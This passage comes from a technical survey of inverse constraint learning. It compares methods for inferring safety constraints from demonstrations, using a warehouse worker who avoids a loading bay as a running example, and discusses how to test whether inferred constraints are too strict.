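P_demo(ξ) is the share of demonstrations that follow run ξ, and P_C(ξ) is the probability of that run under the model with constraints C. The divergence is zero if the two are equal for every run. For the worker's ten detours, it is 2.1 with the bay open and zero with the bay forbidden. The algorithm compares this fall, which is the improvement in fit, with its threshold.

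The threshold is equivalent to a minimum share of runs. Let m be the share of the current model's runs that would violate the new candidate constraint. Forbidding those runs multiplies the probability of every remaining run by 1/(1−m), so the divergence falls by −ln(1−m). With a threshold of 0.1, the learner adds a constraint if more than 9.5 percent of the current model's runs do something that no demonstration did.

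### The 9-by-9 grid experiment

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. An agent moves from the bottom-left to the bottom-right corner, and its reward is the negative of the distance traveled. Some moves produce one of two extra features, called green and blue. The true grid had constraints on squares, moves and features, and the learner started from a version without them.

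For the main result, the researchers drew 100 demonstrations from the noisy-choice model applied to the true grid. The algorithm selected a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then a state constraint, and all three matched true constraints. It missed others, including a ban on stepping diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move, so the model predicted its absence even without a ban. A robot using only the three inferred constraints would break the ban when travelling to the top-left corner.

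They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging results over ten independent draws of demonstrations for each combination. They measured the false positive rate, the share of selected constraints that the true grid doesn't have. The rate rose as the threshold fell and as the number of demonstrations dropped below ten. They chose a threshold of 0.1 as a good balance.

Chance explains this pattern. Once the model includes the real constraints, its predictions match the simulated demonstrators, and it adds a false constraint only if every demonstration happens to miss something that is permitted. If each demonstration has probability m of including it, all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1−m)^N. When m equals a threshold d, this is approximately e^(−dN) for small d.

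| Threshold | Share of runs the model must expect | Chance that 5 demonstrations all miss it | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

These figures are for one candidate that only just reaches the threshold. With about 90 candidates and few demonstrations, some permitted squares will probably go unvisited and end up on the list.

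The experiment can't show what happens when demonstrators have limits, because the simulated ones followed exactly the choice model that the learner assumed. They had no habits, knew the whole grid, and made mistakes only at random and at the assumed rate. The threshold of 0.1 therefore guards against mistaking a square missed by chance for a constraint. Chance could also explain some of the three spurious squares in the test with 16 volunteers, which used the same threshold. If each volunteer crossed the room once, the probability that all of them missed an open square at the threshold was about 20 percent.

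### A probability for each constraint

All the methods above return one constraint set. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead calculates a posterior, which is the probability of each possible set given the demonstrations. As Liu, Xu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm draws a candidate set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them, then calculates how probable the recorded demonstrations would be if a noisily rational demonstrator acted under both. After many draws, the user can take the most probable set or average over the sets, which gives each state its own probability of being forbidden.

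These probabilities are useful when the demonstrations leave doubt. In Chou and colleagues' 5 by 5 grid, for example, the two doubtful squares each have a two-thirds probability of being forbidden if the three remaining answers are equally likely. A square that the demonstrators had no reason to enter keeps its initial probability, which is 50 percent if every set of forbidden squares was equally likely at the start. The engineer can then tell a square with no evidence from one with strong evidence.

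The bay ends up among the squares with strong evidence. If the probability of a rule starts at 50 percent and β is 1 per minute, that probability reaches 99.8 percent after three detours, because the method treats each trip as independent evidence about the site. The posterior's uncertainty comes from having few demonstrations and from constraints that fit equally well. It doesn't include the possibility that the choice model is wrong, so it can be very small even when the inferred constraint is false.

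Papadimitriou and colleagues list the ability to learn from suboptimal demonstrations among their method's advantages. Liu, Xu and colleagues give a likelihood in which a suboptimal demonstrator makes random errors. In their abstract, Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose active learning, in which the learner uses its posterior to choose what data to ask for. If the learner asks about the squares it is least sure of, it won't ask about the bay, because it is more sure of the bay than of those squares.

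*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) combines the Bayesian approach with a fixed list of candidate features. The algorithm estimates whether each feature is a constraint and what its penalty weight is. It repeatedly picks a feature at random and either switches whether that feature counts as a constraint or changes its weight slightly. If the change makes the data at least as probable, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise it keeps the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. Because the algorithm never has to work out a new policy, it needs less computation than most earlier methods.

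In this method, a person sorts runs into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the algorithm looks for penalties that would produce the same order. The data therefore include judgments of runs that break a constraint, which the warehouse records lack.

However, the method uses average reward per step so that it can compare runs of different lengths, and this could lead it to infer a constraint when a run is merely slow. If the only known reward is a loss of one point per minute, a 4-minute trip and a 6-minute trip both average −1. Suppose a supervisor ranks the 4-minute trip higher because it is faster. The known reward can't explain the ranking, so the algorithm has to penalize some feature of the slower route. In one of the paper's tests, the reward also rose as a simulated vehicle got nearer to its goal, so average reward could still favor some routes over others.

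### Constraints at least as strict as the real ones

The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes a confidence level from the user, such as 90 percent, and aims to infer a constraint that is at least as restrictive as the true one with that probability.

The method estimates what fraction of people would judge a given run safe. A network compares the run with each demonstration and adds up partial counts for and against the run being safe. These counts define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. At 90 percent confidence, the method uses the value that the true fraction has a 90 percent probability of exceeding, rather than the middle of the distribution.

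If k demonstrations count in favor of a run and none against, that value is (1−λ)^(1/(k+1)) for a confidence level λ. At 90 percent confidence, it is 0.32 with one demonstration, 0.81 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. The constraint therefore starts out tight and loosens as demonstrations accumulate. Lowering the confidence level also loosens it. At 70 percent, ten demonstrations give 0.90.

In simulations, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues gave the method 150 demonstrations of a walking robot that had to stay out of a region behind it, and tested confidence levels of 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. Both reward and violations of the true constraint fell as the confidence level rose. With the confidence level fixed at 80 percent, reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and violations ended up below 20 percent each time.

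The confidence level limits only the chance of inferring a constraint that is too loose. A learner that forbids everything always satisfies it. If the warehouse has no rule about the bay, any inferred constraint is at least as restrictive as the truth, so a mistaken ban on the bay never counts against the stated 90 percent. The figure is not the probability that the ban is real. Raising the level because mistakes would be serious makes over-restriction more likely.

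The paper's driving example reverses the paper's definition. In it, a 90 percent confidence level means finding a gap d between cars such that, 90 percent of the time, the true minimum safe gap is at least d. A rule requiring a gap of d would then usually be looser than the true constraint. To match the definition, the true minimum safe gap should be at most d.

With this method, the only sign of over-restriction is lost reward. The user sets a target reward and, if the resulting policy falls short, collects more demonstrations so that the constraint can loosen. This worked in the simulations because the demonstrators were programs that the researchers had trained on the true constraints, and between them they presumably used much of the space they were allowed. In the warehouse, a target of 4 minutes would keep the engineer collecting demonstrations of detours forever. If the target were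 the 6 minutes that the worker takes, the policy would meet it at once, and the engineer would have no sign that the constraint was too strict.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether runs that the network rates 80 percent likely to be safe are safe about 80 percent of the time. Their method did better than an earlier one on four of five simulated robots and about as well on the fifth, again with demonstrators that fit its assumptions. They assume optimal demonstrations and name this reliance on infallible experts as a limitation.

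### What more demonstrations can fix

Suppose the worker's corridor splits into two aisles of equal length, and she picks one at random on each trip. After three trips, there is a 1 in 4 chance that she has used only one of them, in which case the learner may forbid the other aisle as well as the bay. After twenty trips the chance is about 1 in 500,000, so the learner has almost certainly dropped any false ban on an aisle. The ban on the bay remains, because she avoids the bay out of habit on every trip.

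More recordings of the same demonstrators can't distinguish a real constraint from a false one that their shared behavior never contradicts. Both remain as recordings accumulate and weakly supported constraints drop out. An engineer who sees this may reasonably trust the constraints that remain, so the extra data can make the remaining error harder to see.

The choice model gives a demonstrator some chance of taking every permitted action, so only forbidden actions have zero probability. With enough data, the learner must therefore conclude that anything nobody ever does is either forbidden or unattractive. Liu, Xu and colleagues connect the model to bounded rationality, the idea that people often settle for a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best one. A worker who found a satisfactory route years ago and never tried another fits that idea, but under this model she appears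 to be obeying a rule.

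## Collecting data that separate a rule from a limitation

An observation helps separate a rule from a habit only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another, so more records of the same trip can't help. The table lists what she or a colleague would probably do in six situations.

| What the engineer observes | The site forbids the bay | She can't climb the ledge with a parcel | She doesn't know the way through | She goes around out of habit | She is wary of forklifts |
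|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trip again | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| A trip with empty hands that is shorter through the bay | Avoids | Enters | Avoids | May enter | Avoids |
| A stronger colleague who knows the building and trained elsewhere | Avoids | Enters | Enters | Enters | May avoid |
| The same trip when the detour takes 10 minutes | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | May enter | Probably enters |
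| Her choice between recordings of the two routes | Detour | Bay | Bay | Either | Detour |
| Her answer to "Are we allowed in the bay?" | No | Yes | Unsure | Yes or unsure | Yes |

The rows run roughly from least to most demanding. The warehouse may already hold records of other tasks and other workers, while a longer detour disrupts work. Asking one question takes little time, but collecting enough answers to train a model takes people many hours.

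### Other tasks in the same building

Kim and colleagues give the fullest account of learning from several tasks. They treat constraint inference as a game between a policy player, who looks for the behavior that earns the most reward, and a constraint player, who looks for a constraint that this behavior breaks and the demonstrator's does not. Each round has two steps:

1. Given the current constraint cᵢ, find the policy πᵢ that earns the most reward without costing more under cᵢ than the demonstrator's policy does.
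2. Choose the next constraint so that it charges the learner's policies as much as possible and the demonstrator as little as possible:

$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big]-R(c).$$

J(π, c) is the average total cost of a run under policy π, π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and T is the number of steps in a run. The penalty R(c) keeps the constraint from changing too abruptly between rounds.

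Kim and colleagues say that constraint inference typically forbids everything the expert did not do, and they attribute this to learning from a single task. Researchers usually add some randomness to a policy during training so that it explores, which means the learner occasionally visits every state it can reach. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every state that the demonstrator never visited. Such a constraint would probably work badly on a different task.

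Their remedy is to collect demonstrations of K tasks that have different rewards but share the same environment and constraints. The policy player now solves all K tasks, and the constraint player picks a single constraint by adding the cost differences across tasks. It can choose only constraints under which every demonstrator's total cost is zero or less.

The test used a simulated maze of 100 squares, 36 of them walls. A four-legged robot started at the top left or bottom left and had to reach one of ten goals in the rightmost column. The robot could pass through walls but incurred a penalty for each step inside one. The learner received demonstrations but not the locations of the walls.

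From demonstrations of only one goal, the learner found all 36 wall squares but also marked 15 open squares as walls, including seven of the ten goals. Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each goal and combined the ten results. Averaging them still marked 16 open squares as walls, and marking every square that any network had marked raised the number to 33. When they trained one network on all ten tasks, their printed map matches the true maze in every square.

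Averaging the ten networks probably fails because nine of them come from tasks in which nobody heads for a given goal, so all nine can forbid it. In joint training, the demonstrators' many visits to the goal in one task outweigh the learner's stray visits in the other nine.

Other tasks can also show that the warehouse worker's bay isn't off limits. Suppose she fetches empty trolleys from a charging room, and the short route there runs through the bay. If she walks through it empty-handed, the site can't have a general ban on entering. Her original detour is then probably due to the ledge or to a habit specific to the parcel route.

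### How many tasks are enough

A few tasks were enough in the maze, but recovering a constraint exactly can take far more. Kim and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible if there are as many optimal demonstrators as pairs of state and action, the constraint limits every demonstrator, and none is a mixture of the others. They call these conditions quite strong. For a floor of 81 squares with 8 possible steps from each, they could mean 648 tasks.

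They therefore also prove a weaker result. If tasks arrive at random from a fixed distribution, a learner that has seen enough of them finds a constraint under which its policies for new tasks are, on average, nearly as safe and rewarding as the demonstrators'. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the square of the length of a run.

Like their single-task guarantee, this one measures the learner only against the demonstrators, so it gives no protection against their limits.

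In single-task tests, the demonstrators were policies that the researchers had trained to respect a speed limit or to stay on one side of a line. The learner could consider only constraints of the right form. After ten rounds, its estimate of the speed limit was off by 0.006 from the true value of 0.75, and its estimate of the line was exact to three decimals. The researchers also tested their own version of Chou and colleagues' method, which samples better-scoring runs. Its estimates were off by 0.246 for the speed limit and 0.311 for the line.

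They repeated these tests with worse demonstrators by adding random noise to every action. The learner no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy demonstrators and was just as safe. Random noise is easier to tell apart from a constraint than a habit is, because a noisy demonstrator will sometimes wander into open squares that a demonstrator with a habit avoids.

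### A limitation that follows the demonstrator

Data from several tasks help only if the worker's limitation affects some of the tasks and not others. If she has never learned that the bay leads anywhere, she will avoid it whether she is carrying parcels, fetching trolleys or going to lunch. The constraint player then finds missed reward in every task, and a ban on the bay explains all of it, so the false ban looks better supported than it did with one task.

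Qadri and colleagues prove a version of this for vehicles. They show that the learner recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a given vehicle can no longer avoid failure. This result also holds for several tasks if the vehicle stays the same. Adding tasks takes the vehicle to more of the safe states, but a safe driver never enters the tube, whatever the task.

One test of this used Kim and colleagues' algorithm and about 200 pairs of start and goal around a circular obstacle. One simulated car could change its speed and direction by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile one by only 0.7. The constraint learned from the more agile car closely matched the obstacle, but the one learned from the less agile car covered a visibly larger area, so using about 200 tasks did not remove that car's limits from the result.

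A similar warning comes from work on safety filters, programs that adjust a robot's commands only when those commands would lead to danger. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train such a filter from demonstrations and a reference controller, the program that steers the robot when safety is not at stake. They note that if the expert departs from the reference controller where following it is safe, the learner will count the states the expert skipped as part of the constraint. Their experiments don't measure this effect, because their simulated experts followed the reference controller wherever it was safe.

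### Workers with different limits

If a limitation belongs to one person, we can detect it from records of other people. Suppose a new worker who trained at another site takes a parcel to the dispatch desk. If the site has a rule, she takes the detour. If it doesn't, she takes it with a probability of about 16 percent, because 5 percent of workers detour out of fixed habit and the rest occasionally detour at random, at β = 1 per minute. Ten detours by the original worker left the belief that there is a rule at 51 percent, and one detour by the new worker raises it to 86 percent.

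If she walks through the bay, no rule is stopping her. She may still have permission the others lack, or be breaking a rule nobody has told her about. Both are more likely for someone new to the site, so it is worth recording an experienced worker as well.

When everyone avoids the bay, the learner can conclude that they share whatever keeps them out. It could be a rule, a ledge that none of them can climb with a parcel, a site map that leaves the bay out, or shared controls, like the gamepad in Li and colleagues' study. It is therefore useful to compare people who differ in the suspected limitation, such as a strong worker and a weak one if the ledge may be the cause.

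Qadri and colleagues suggest using such differences between vehicles to recover the true constraint. The learner would infer a constraint from each vehicle's demonstrations and forbid only the states that all of these constraints forbid. They have not tested the idea. If a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² and a car that brakes at 8 m/s² both approach a wall at 10 meters per second, the truck needs 12.5 meters to stop and the car needs 6.25, and their inferred constraints forbid those distances before the wall. The combined constraint would still forbid the last 6.25 meters, because the car cannot stop in less.

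Differences between experts can provably help when inferring rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who differ in how much they discount the future or in the environment they act in, and gives a condition, checkable in advance, under which their behavior reveals the reward up to a constant. The result doesn't cover constraints. It also applies only to experts who differ in these known ways, and the warehouse engineer doesn't know how the workers differ.

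### Workers with different preferences

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, also learn from different demonstrators, but their demonstrators differ in what they want. The method starts with a mixed set of runs that aren't labelled by demonstrator. It repeatedly estimates which type of demonstrator made each run, fits a reward to each type, and forbids an unvisited state if doing so makes the runs of all types together more probable.

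In a test by Shah and colleagues, one type of simulated demonstrator preferred to walk on grass and the other on rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten runs of each type, the method marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither type had any reason to visit. Shah and colleagues attribute these extra tiles to limited coverage. They also warn that if the threshold is too low, the algorithm will mark tiles that people merely dislike as forbidden.

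The preferences had little effect on false constraints. Over 50 repeated draws, a model with two types of person wrongly marked about 2.1 percent of the open tiles as forbidden, compared with 2.2 percent for a model with only one type. The rate varied far more from draw to draw than between the two models.

This work helps with only one of the warehouse explanations, that some workers want something other than speed. If one group likes the walk past the window and another group takes the bay, the second group's visits show that the bay isn't off limits, and the method attributes the first group's detours to its reward. The work doesn't help when no worker knows about the route through the bay or none can take it, since its simulated people knew the whole map and had no difficulty moving through it. The test also can't show whether the method tells a ban from a shared dislike, because both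 types of simulated people disliked water and were barred from it, and the method reported both the dislike and the ban.

### Making the detour longer

A cautious worker goes around the bay because she doesn't mind spending an extra 2 minutes. The engineer can increase the extra time. Suppose building work lengthens the detour to 10 minutes while the way through the bay still takes 4, so that avoiding the bay now takes 6 minutes longer.

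Suppose also that three colleagues take the detour too. One person trained all of them, so their shared detour adds almost nothing to the belief of 51 percent. If there is no rule, let each of them switch to the bay with probability 0.7 once the detour takes 10 minutes. All three then refuse with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If there is a rule and they obey it, they refuse for certain. When all three refuse, the belief in a rule becomes

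$$\frac{0.51}{0.51+0.49\times 0.3^{3}}\approx 0.97 .$$

The three refusals have to come from three people. If one worker refuses three times, her refusals probably reflect a single decision, and the belief rises only to about 78 percent.

The engineer also has to estimate the figure of 0.7. A reasonable way is to lengthen a familiar route elsewhere in the building, where everyone agrees that the alternative is open, and count how many people switch. The result depends heavily on this number. If only 30 percent would switch, three refusals raise the belief to 75 percent.

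A bigger weakness is that workers who can't use the bay or have never heard of it will take the detour however long it is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that, without any rule, a shared obstacle keeps all the workers out. Three refusals then raise the belief in a rule to 89 percent instead of 97, and further refusals can't raise it above 91. The engineer has to rule out such obstacles separately, for example by showing the workers the way through and having them carry a parcel over a similar ledge before the test.

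People also break rules when obeying them becomes a burden. Suppose one worker in ten would break a real rule to save 6 minutes. If only one of the three workers switches, the probability that the rule exists is about 57 percent, slightly higher than before the test, because the other two still refused. If two switch, it falls to 6 percent.

Soft constraints complicate the test further, because workers following them also respond to incentives. Suppose the site allows each worker two crossings of the bay per day. A worker who saves her crossings for the trips where they help most will go around on an ordinary trip and cut through when the detour takes 10 minutes. She looks like a cautious worker who takes the risk when the detour is long enough, but she is following a rule. To tell the two apart, the engineer can lengthen the detour on all her trips and count her crossings. A worker with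 an allowance will stop at two a day however long the detour is, whereas a cautious worker will cross more often as it gets longer.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives theoretical support for changing the environment. Watching an agent in one fixed environment isn't enough to identify its reward. The paper proves that a learner that can freely change how actions lead from state to state can reconstruct the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, using only a logarithmic number of experiments. If the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

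Their results concern rewards, but the warehouse engineer can use the same idea to measure reluctance. If the worker values keeping out of the bay at somewhere between 0 and 16 minutes, the engineer can start with a detour 8 minutes longer than the bay route and halve the remaining range with each test. Four tests locate the value to within a minute if her choices are consistent. If she still avoids the bay when the detour is 16 minutes longer, she is either very reluctant or following a hard rule, and the engineer has to find out which by other means.

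An incentive test can be dangerous when the rule is real. Extra minutes may tempt someone into a bay where forklifts are turning, and the engineer's test could cause the accident that the rule exists to prevent. Using a simulator avoids this danger, and so does asking people what they would do.

### Asking the demonstrator

The engineer can show the worker recordings of the two routes and ask which she would choose. She can answer without having to climb the ledge or find the way. Ghosal and colleagues' seven volunteers struggled with the controls but chose almost perfectly between finished runs. If the worker picks the route through the bay, she has no objection to it and didn't take it because she either couldn't manage it or didn't know about it.

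If she picks the detour, the engineer still doesn't know whether she is cautious or obeying a rule. Without putting anyone at risk, the engineer can change the times in the recordings, say to 4 minutes against 20, to test whether the incentive changes her choice. Her answers are weaker evidence than behavior, because people may be braver or more obedient in front of a screen than on the floor.

Demonstrations never contain the avoided behavior, so yes-or-no questions about it supply missing information, though what the answer means depends on the wording. A cautious worker and an obedient one would both answer no to "Would you walk through the bay?" Asking "Are we allowed to walk through the bay?" distinguishes caution from obedience to a rule, provided the worker knows the answer.

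She may not know it. She may remember the months when builders had the bay closed and think it is still closed, or she may have mistaken a colleague's advice for a prohibition. She also has a reason to say no when unsure, because she could be blamed for wrongly saying the bay is open but would hardly be blamed for wrongly saying it is closed.

Suppose workers call the bay forbidden 95 percent of the time when it is, and 30 percent of the time when it isn't. If she says it is forbidden, the probability that the bay is forbidden rises from 51 to 77 percent. If she says it is allowed, the probability drops to 7 percent. The second answer changes the probability more because people forget real rules less often than they imagine false ones.

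Explanations are the most informative answers a demonstrator can give, but also the least reliable. Someone who goes around the bay out of habit may have no reason for it, but if asked she will probably give a sensible one, such as avoiding the forklifts. She isn't lying, but the reason she gives may not be the cause. It is still useful because it suggests something to check. If she mentions the ledge, the engineer can watch her make the trip without a parcel. If she says that a supervisor told her to stay out, the engineer can ask the supervisor whether that is true, whether the instruction covered everyone, and whether it applied only during the week when the floor was wet.

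Asking can also change the person's behavior. A worker who learns from the question that the bay leads to the dispatch desk may use it the next morning, so it is better to finish recording ordinary trips and incentive tests before asking.

### Choosing the next demonstration

Active learning means that the learner chooses which data to collect next. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, apply it to constraints with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate at each point in space together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm works as follows:

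1. Use the KKT conditions to find the points where the demonstrations press against an unknown constraint, and train the model on them.
2. Draw several constraints that the model considers plausible.
3. On the boundary of each, find the point where the model is least certain.
4. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest permitted path between them would probably press against the boundary at that point.
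5. Ask for a demonstration between them, add it to the data, and start again.

In simulation, the algorithm recovered three obstacle shapes from the runs of a small steered vehicle and correctly classified 99.6 to 100 percent of the sampled points as safe or unsafe. With random starts and goals, the figure was 94.9 to 99.1 percent. Most of the difference came from points near the edges of the obstacles. For a simulated quadcopter, the algorithm classified 99.2 percent of points correctly, compared with 94.2 percent for random choices. Qiu and colleagues also tested the method on a real seven-joint robot arm and report fewer errors than with random choices.

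The method collects demonstrations where coverage is missing, but it does not test whether a demonstrator was following a rule. Qiu and colleagues assume that every demonstration is locally optimal, which held in the simulations because an optimizer computed the demonstrations. If the cautious truck driver stops at 7 meters instead of 10, that assumption fails, and the KKT conditions place a constraint at 7. The model's uncertainty is then low at that point because a demonstration has touched the inferred boundary there. The algorithm selects new demonstrations where uncertainty is higher, so the false limit is among the last places it would test.

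The learner's requests may still expose a limitation by accident, since each new start and goal is a new task. A driver who has to deliver to a dock beyond a limit the learner wrongly inferred will cross it. As with any collection of tasks, this fails if the driver is just as cautious in each one.

Zhang and colleagues collect no additional data, which they present as an advantage because real-world exploration can be unsafe. But the alternatives they generate count as forbidden only if the demonstrator was optimal, so those alternatives can't be used to test whether she was.

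To target the ambiguity itself, a learner would choose the observation that is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the rule the most. With a belief of p, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the learner is certain. The expected information from an observation is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards. The table starts from a belief of 51 percent and uses the same assumptions as the examples above.

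| Possible result of the next observation | Chance if there is a rule | Chance if there is none | Belief in a rule after this result | Expected information from looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same worker takes the detour again | 100% | almost 100% | 51% | almost 0 bits |
| A worker says the bay is forbidden | 95% | 30% | 77% | 0.37 bits |
| One worker refuses when the detour takes 10 minutes | 100% | 30% | 78% | 0.50 bits |
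| A worker who trained elsewhere takes the detour | 100% | 16% | 86% | 0.66 bits |
| A supervisor who is right 19 times in 20 says the bay is forbidden | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.71 bits |

These numbers are guesses, and an engineer should replace them with local ones, but the calculation takes a few minutes and can save days of recording. It also shows when an easy observation is enough. In this example, a conversation with a well-informed supervisor is more useful than an incentive test with one worker, and it doesn't require anyone to block a corridor.

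## Testing a recovered constraint and deciding whether to enforce it

Once an engineer has recovered a constraint and has some evidence about where it came from, someone has to decide whether a robot should obey it. Published evaluations are of limited help with this decision because most check whether a learned constraint is strict enough, and few check whether it is too strict.

### What the published measures detect

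Nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey, so researchers can't use recordings of drivers to check whether a learner inferred the right ones. Liu, Luo and colleagues therefore add a known constraint to each environment in their benchmark, train a program to respect it, and give that program's runs to the learner. They then train a new policy under the inferred constraint and report its violation rate, which is how often it breaks the true constraint during a run, and its feasible reward, which is what it earns before its first violation.

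Over-restriction sometimes shows up as low feasible reward, but it doesn't raise the violation rate, because a robot that never moves has a violation rate of zero. In the benchmark's test with a four-legged robot that must not walk too far backward, all four methods had violation rates between 0 and 2 percent, but their feasible rewards ranged from about 7,200 to 13,700. The methods with low rewards may have learned constraints that forbid too much, or their policies may have trained badly, and these two measures can't distinguish the explanations.

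A constraint can be wrong even when both numbers look good. In the grid tests where most inferred regions were too large, three of the four methods still produced policies that closely matched the expert's, because the policy had no reason to visit the extra forbidden squares in that task.

Comparing the inferred region with the true one avoids this problem, but the usual overlap score mixes two errors. It divides the area that both regions share by the area that either covers. If ten squares are really forbidden, a learner that marks those ten plus ten open ones scores 10/20, or 0.5, and a learner that marks only five of the ten scores 5/10, also 0.5. It is more useful to report the share of marked squares that are really forbidden, which is 50 percent for the first learner and 100 percent for the second.

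| Measure | What happens when the learner forbids open space |
|---|---|
| Violation rate | Stays the same or improves |
| Reward on the same task | Falls only if the open space was useful for that task |
| Overlap with the true region | Falls, but also falls when the learner misses forbidden space |
| Share of marked space that is really forbidden | Falls |
| Reward on a new task or with another robot | Falls if the new task or robot needs the space |

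Every environment in the benchmark also contains a real constraint, and Liu, Luo and colleagues chose the limits so that an agent not given them would break them. The benchmark can therefore test whether a learner makes a real constraint too large, but not how often it reports a constraint where none exists.

### Experiments that vary the demonstrators

Liu, Luo and colleagues tested imperfect demonstrations by making the demonstrating program take random actions until 20, 50 or 80 percent of its runs broke the true constraint. As the share rose, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward. One method was least affected, though its performance also dropped sharply at 80 percent. Demonstrations that break a constraint tend to make the inferred one too loose. The warehouse worker may have the opposite flaw, since she does less than the rules allow.

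Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same recordings and call them suboptimal, meaning runs that contain at least one violation. Readers should check which meaning a paper uses when it describes a method as robust to suboptimal demonstrations, because robustness to rule-breakers does not imply robustness to slow or cautious people.

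Another of the benchmark's tests added random noise to the simulated robots' movements. With moderate noise, two of the methods inferred stricter constraints and their violation rates fell. Liu, Luo and colleagues describe this as a benefit, and on their measures it is, but a constraint that tightens because of noise matches the real rule less closely.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) includes demonstrators who obey the rules but lack skill. People steered simulated robots with a keyboard, and the 40 recorded runs per task contain no violations. In a task where a robot must reach goals among hazards, the people earned an average reward of 11.4, while a program that ignored the hazards earned 27.5. Avoiding the hazards accounts for some of the difference, and the keyboard probably does too. The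 share due to each is unclear because the paper's main results don't include a program trained to respect the true hazards.

Kim and colleagues come closest to varying skill alone, when they add random noise to every action. But none of the studies discussed here gradually lowers the skill of demonstrators who always obey a known constraint and measures how the inferred constraint grows. The benchmark would make this easy. A researcher could hide a route from its rule-abiding program, cap the program's speed or make it keep an extra meter from obstacles, then discard any run that breaks the constraint. Without such results, an engineer has to test each recovered constraint individually.

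### Rerunning the inference with other assumptions

The cheapest test is to see how much a constraint depends on the assumed level of skill:

1. Measure how far the demonstrator falls short on trips where every rule is known, and estimate her β there.
2. Rerun the inference with the suboptimality margin δ rising from zero until no constraints remain. For each constraint, note the δ at which it disappears.
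3. Rerun it with a range of β around the measured value, and note where each constraint appears.
4. Keep the constraints that survive every value the measurements allow.

Suppose a method that samples faster runs returns three constraints for the warehouse. Using the bay would save the worker 2 minutes of 6, so the ban on it disappears at δ = 6/4 − 1 = 0.5. Using a one-way aisle would save 1 minute, so the ban on it disappears at 0.2. The ban on a single square of open floor that she goes around disappears at 0.04. If her slowest trip on familiar routes took 25 percent longer than the best possible time, setting δ to 0.25 leaves only the ban on the bay.

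The value at which each constraint disappears is worth recording even when the constraint passes the test, since one that disappears at 0.26 is much weaker than one that disappears at 0.5. A real rule that adds little time also disappears early, so failing the test means only that the records don't support the constraint.

Varying β catches a different kind of error. The unused 15-minute corridor is inferred to be forbidden only if β is below about 0.25 per minute, so an engineer who measured 0.87 can drop that constraint. The ban on the bay is inferred at every β, but a worker's fixed habit would give the same result, so this is not evidence that the rule exists.

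### Leaving out people and tasks

The engineer can also check a constraint against behavior that the learner hasn't seen:

1. Set aside all the runs of one person.
2. Infer constraints from everyone else's runs.
3. Check whether the runs set aside break any of them.
4. Repeat for each person, and then in the same way for each task.

If a run breaks an inferred constraint, either the constraint is false or the person who made the run broke a rule. Suppose two of ten workers break inferred constraints, and the site manager confirms that both were allowed where they went. Then about one new worker in five would do something legitimate that the learner forbids. The rate should be slightly lower for constraints inferred from all ten.

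The same reruns show which constraints depend on one person. If only one worker makes trips where the bay is the shorter way, the inferred ban on the bay disappears when the engineer leaves out her records. The ban depends on her behavior alone, even if the inference used many workers' records.

Testing a recovered constraint on tasks left out of training can expose large errors quickly. In Kim and colleagues' maze, demonstrations of the other goals would have contradicted the constraint learned from demonstrations of only one goal. The test will miss errors caused by a habit, a missing map or a set of controls that affects every demonstrator on every task.

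### Checking that known tasks are still possible

1. List the tasks that people at the site do legitimately, including rare ones such as working around a trolley that blocks the corridor.
2. Find the best policy for each task under the recovered constraint.
3. Flag every task that has no solution, that starts in a forbidden state, or that takes longer than people take.

If the demonstrator does better on a task than the best policy under the recovered constraint, that is strong evidence that the constraint is wrong. For example, if a worker walks her route in 6 minutes and the best policy under the constraint needs 7, the constraint forbids part of what she does. Methods that train a neural network can produce this error, but Scobee and Sastry's method can't, because it never forbids anything that appears in a demonstration.

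Papadopoulos and Vouros report a failure of this kind. In one task, a simulated car must press buttons among obstacles. The human demonstrators averaged a reward of 14.1 with no violations. A policy trained with VICRL, a method from Liu, Luo and colleagues that learns a distribution over possible constraints, averaged −14.1. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that VICRL tends to restrict the policy so much that it fails on complicated tasks.

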